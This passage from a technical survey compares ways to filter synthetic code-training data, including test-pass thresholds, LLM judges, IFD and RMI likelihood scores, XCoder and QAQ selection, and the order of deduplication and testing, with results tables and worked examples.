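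Training experiments support a looser threshold, within limits. Gureja and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of instances that had passed different shares of their tests. Thresholds of 60% to 80% generally produced better student models than a threshold of 100%. On LBPP, lowering the threshold to 70% gained about one point when the tests covered edge cases but lost half a point when they were simple, because a response that fails some simple tests is more likely to be wrong than one that fails some edge-case tests.

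Better tests mattered more than the threshold. Asking the test writer to target edge cases and neglected logic raised the average score by three points. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail added another point. Both prompts included the solutions, which seems to conflict with the 2026 result. But they were also more specific than the prompt for the simple tests, so this experiment doesn't show that seeing the code helps.

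### Asking a language model to judge

A judge model can assess things that tests can't, such as whether an instruction is clear or an explanation matches the code. It can also be misled by details that don't affect correctness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 correct and 200 wrong Python programs, then retested them with comments added or variables renamed. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

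| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comments describing another task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

If 70% of a dataset's responses are correct, filtering with this judge, without any changes, would raise the share to 84% but discard about one correct response in seven. Newer models are probably better judges, but teachers still tend to add confident comments to their code. Removing the comments before judging is an easy precaution. Having the judge write test cases first didn't eliminate the bias.

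Tests are better for choosing among several responses to one task. Wang and colleagues generated ten programs for each HumanEval problem and picked one. A random pick was correct 62.6% of the time, GPT-4's pick 72.6%, and the program that passed the most generated tests 76.2%. However, GPT-4 was more accurate at judging single programs, because one faulty test can make a correct program fail. A faulty test affects a ranking less because it usually lowers every good candidate's score by the same amount.

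A judge can filter a whole dataset as well as tests can, or better. In Gureja and colleagues' experiments, students trained on responses chosen by a judge did about as well as those trained on responses chosen with the edge-case tests, though the two methods agreed on only a third of the data. In *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on instances with top marks from a judge scored 80.5% on HumanEval+, compared with 78.4% for one trained on instances that passed all their tests and 77.8% for one trained on a random sample.

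### Likelihood scores

A model's token probabilities can provide a score without any tests or written judgments. *Perplexity* is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token from the first section. The *Instruction-Following Difficulty* (IFD) score compares the perplexity of a response $y$ with and without its instruction $x$:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}.$$

If the average loss is 0.80 without the instruction and 0.60 with it, the score is $e^{-0.20}$, or 0.82. A score near 1 means the instruction hardly helps predict the response. The task may be hard, or the response may belong to a different task, and the score doesn't show which. It also can't reliably detect small mistakes. Correcting `longest_streak` for empty lists changes only a few tokens, so the average loss barely changes.

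Lv, Xia and Huang (2025), in *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation*, divided each dataset into ten clusters and kept the highest-scoring instances in each, so that no topic disappeared. A DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B student trained on 40% of OSS-Instruct selected this way averaged 66.9% on HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, compared with 65.7% when trained on 30% and 66.1% on the full dataset. These differences are small, and a random 40% might have done as well. Selection by IFD did worse than random choice in a later comparison on another dataset, described below.

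### XCoder's selection algorithm

XCoder combines three criteria. Wang and colleagues first reduced their 2.5 million instances to a pool of 336,000. A scorer based on LLaMA3-8B estimated the complexity of each instruction. To train it, they had evolved Code Alpaca's instructions for four rounds and taught the model to predict the round. The quality score was the number of generated tests that the response passed, out of 12. The algorithm then works like this:

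```text
for every instance in the pool:
    c = complexity, q = tests passed   (both normalized)
    s = a * c + (1 - a) * q
sort the pool by s, highest first
selected = []
for each instance in that order:
    add it if its similarity to the closest
        selected instruction is below 0.945
    stop when the budget is full
```

High complexity can offset failed tests in the score. With $a = 0.5$, an instance with $c = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$ scores 0.65 and ranks above a simpler one with $c = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$, which scores 0.60.

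The last condition differs from the paper, which says to add an instance when its embedding *distance* to the nearest selected one is below 0.945. Taken literally, that rule would accept close copies of selected instances and reject anything new. It makes sense only if 0.945 is a similarity, so anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should check this condition.

The ablation added one criterion at a time. The student was LLaMA3-8B, and the scores are from LiveCodeBench.

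| Selection | 40,000 instances | Easy problems | 80,000 instances | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.5 | 31.0 | 11.8 | 30.3 |
| Complexity | 13.3 | 34.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Complexity and quality | 15.0 | 39.4 | 16.8 | 41.6 |
| All three | 16.5 | 43.7 | 16.8 | 43.7 |

At 40,000 instances, the full method beat random selection by five points, or about 20 problems if the benchmark version had 400. Each step added only six or seven problems, which is weak evidence for any one criterion. At 80,000 instances, the diversity step added nothing to pass@1 but about two points on the easy problems. There may have been little room for improvement, since 160,000 selected instances reached only 17.0.

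Random sampling also reached 16.8 with 320,000 instances, nearly the whole pool, so XCoder matched that score with a quarter of the data. Choosing the 40,000 longest instructions gave 13.0, close to the complexity scorer's 13.6 in the same comparison, so length is a substitute that takes little compute.

The quality score takes a lot of computation. If an instance has 700 tokens and its tests have another 400, having a 70-billion-parameter model write the tests takes about as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter student on that instance for four or five epochs. Computing the score makes sense for a dataset that many people will use, but not as a way to save computation on one training run.

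The criteria also favored different sources. GitHub changes, which are written by people, made up the largest share of the 160,000 instances with the highest quality scores but only 0.1% of the 160,000 most complex. When the team applied the diversity rule to the combined ranking, GitHub changes rose from the smallest source to the second largest.

### Predicting the instruction from the response

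Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, a paper from March, reverse the direction of IFD. Their score measures how much the response helps a model to predict the instruction:

$$\text{RMI} = \log \text{PPL}(x) - \log \text{PPL}(x \mid y).$$

If the instruction's average loss is 2.5 on its own and 1.3 after the response, the reverse mutual information (RMI) score is 1.2.

A very low score is a sign that the instruction and response don't belong together. One instance from their data, which scores −0.13, has the instruction "Hi!" and a response that begins with "compensated, let's get you the help you need". A very high score is also suspicious. Another instruction asks how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix", which doesn't exist, and the response repeats the invented terms before giving some generic code. The repetition makes the instruction easy to predict, so the score is 3.37.

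Short, predictable instructions have little room for a high score, so Lei and colleagues sort the instances into ten groups by $\text{PPL}(x)$ and rank them within each group. They do this with a strong model and a weak one, and keep the 25% of instances whose rank under the strong model most exceeds their rank under the weak one. The idea is that both models detect simple repetition, but only the strong one detects a real connection.

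They tested this on about 310,000 instances with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B as the student.

| Instances kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 59.5 |
| 25%, strong model ranks higher (QAQ) | 72.0 | 58.7 |
| 25%, weak model ranks higher | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| 25%, just above the middle of the strong model's ranking | 72.6 | 58.5 |
| 25%, highest RMI | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| 25%, lowest RMI | 67.7 | 54.8 |
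| 25%, by IFD | 66.5 | 54.8 |
| 25%, random | 69.5 | 57.7 |

The model trained on QAQ's selection nearly matched the one trained on the full dataset, but it solved only four more problems on each benchmark than the one trained on a random selection. These results come from the best checkpoint of a single run, so a gap of this size could be chance. The evidence against using the lowest-scoring instances is stronger, because training on them gave worse results than training on random ones on both benchmarks.

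The explanation based on strong and weak models looks doubtful. If it were right, instances the weak model ranked higher should have been poor training data, but training on them gave the best MBPP+ score in the table, with 11 more problems solved than after training on the full dataset. The method also worked when Lei and colleagues replaced the weak model with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is better at code than their strong one. They conclude that disagreement between the two models matters more than the difference in their ability.

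On a second dataset, a model trained on a random quarter of the data scored 65.2% on HumanEval+ and 53.2% on MBPP+, while one trained on all of it scored 66.5% and 53.2%. Matching the full dataset is therefore weak evidence that a selection method works. The model trained on QAQ's selection tied with the random-quarter model on HumanEval+ and solved 12 more MBPP+ problems. Using QAQ to find the highest- and lowest-scoring instances to read seems better justified than using it to choose the dataset.

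### How strict filters remove hard tasks

Filtering for correct responses favors easy tasks, as with Code Llama's interview questions. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenCodeReasoning* that this bias can outweigh the benefit of correctness. They used DeepSeek-R1 to generate 445,618 responses with long reasoning to contest problems that already had tests. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all the responses, on those that passed the tests, and on an equal number that failed.

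| Training data | Instances | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct responses | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect responses | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The unfiltered set had an unfair advantage because it was almost three times as large as either of the others. Those two sets were equal in size, and the student trained on wrong answers still scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on correct answers. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect responses belonged to harder problems. They did not use tests to filter their final dataset of 736,712 instances, prioritizing varied instructions over correct solutions.

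Correct answers are still better for the student than wrong ones. Gureja and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses to the *same* problems, with 41,000 instances of each, and the student trained on correct responses scored three points higher. In another of their experiments, raising the share of hard problems from 20% to 40% at the expense of easy ones improved the score by six points. The benefit of correctness is therefore too small to justify losing the hard half of the dataset.

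They also found that requiring a response to pass two generated tests instead of one raised the average score by three points, but requiring three or four lowered it again and left easier problems. This is probably because the second test removes many bad responses, while later tests remove fewer of them and more hard tasks.

Database queries show a similar pattern. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) compares filters for teacher-written pairs of questions and SQL queries. Accuracy was 60.7% with a filter that discarded 80% of the pairs and 65.7% with one that discarded 20%. The gap was nine points on the hardest queries. The filters used different criteria, so the amount discarded may not be the only cause.

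Filtering may not be worthwhile when answers include long reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (2025), the data project from the section on deduplication, tried several answer filters and found none that beat training on every answer. However, both this project and *OpenCodeReasoning* used a strong teacher whose wrong answers still contain a lot of sensible reasoning. A model can learn much less from a short wrong function like `longest_streak`.

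### Comparing five ways to improve the data

Kuang, Tian and colleagues compared five techniques in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (December 2025). They started with human-written solutions from the training sets of three benchmarks and fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average pass@1.

| Technique | APPS | CodeContests | MBPP |
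|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 8.8 | 6.4 | 39.0 |
| Augmentation: add rewritten versions of the same programs | 9.2 | 7.0 | 39.1 |
| Cleaning: remove code with errors or severe warnings | 9.7 | 7.0 | 41.1 |
| Selection: keep the 20% with the most consistent style | 9.5 | 9.0 | 41.5 |
| Refactoring: reformat and tidy the code | 10.0 | 7.0 | 42.0 |
| Synthesis: have a stronger model write new solutions | 14.2 | 11.1 | 43.7 |
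| Synthesis and refactoring | 14.3 | 8.6 | 43.9 |
| Cleaning and selection | 8.4 | 7.6 | 40.4 |

Synthesis clearly worked best. It replaced a solution only if one of five new attempts passed the problem's tests, and otherwise kept the original, so the student model got better responses without losing any hard tasks.

Combining techniques added almost nothing. Synthesis with refactoring, the best pair overall, scored 0.15 points higher than synthesis alone on both APPS and MBPP, and 2.5 points lower on CodeContests. The gain on APPS amounts to three more solved problems across all four models. Students trained on data that was cleaned and then selected scored lower on APPS than those trained on the original data. They also had fewer updates, because both steps discard instances and every dataset was used for ten epochs.

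These results come from small student models and human-written data, so they are only a rough guide for cleaning a teacher's output. Paired techniques also always ran in the same order, with selection last, so the results don't show whether the order matters.

### The same filters in a different order

An invented example shows that it can. A dataset of 10,000 instances covers 4,000 tasks. Some tasks appear four times, each with different wording and a separately written response. The builder wants to keep one instance per task, with a response that passes its tests. The table's last two columns give the number of tasks left.

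| Tasks | Instances per task | Responses that pass | Deduplicate, then test | Test, then deduplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 4 | 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 hard | 4 | 30% | 300 | 760 |
| 2,000 unusual | 1 | 60% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 2,400 | 2,960 |

If the builder deduplicates first, each hard task has one response left, with a 30% chance of passing. If the builder tests first, at least one of the four responses passes with probability $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, so the dataset keeps more than twice as many hard tasks.

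Testing first means testing 10,000 responses instead of 4,000, and it helps less if the teacher makes the same mistake every time. A sensible compromise is to delete only exact repeats before testing and to choose among the reworded versions afterwards. *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) describes filters for OpenCodeInstruct that follow this order. They require high marks from a judge and a pass on every test, and only then keep the best response to each repeated instruction. Even in this order, the strict filters keep only about 500,000 of the 5 million instances.

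Any limit on the number of instances should be applied after deduplication. In the invented case, 6,000 responses pass the checks. If the builder draws 2,000 of them at random and then deduplicates, only about 1,500 distinct tasks remain. Deduplicating before the draw gives 2,000 distinct tasks.

Testing first still leaves 1,040 tasks without a passing response, all of them hard or unusual. The builder can ask for more attempts or use a stronger teacher instead of deleting them. If those fail too, a sample of 50 is worth reading to see whether the instructions are unsolvable, the tests are wrong or the tasks are just difficult. The builder needs to delete only the tasks with unsolvable instructions.
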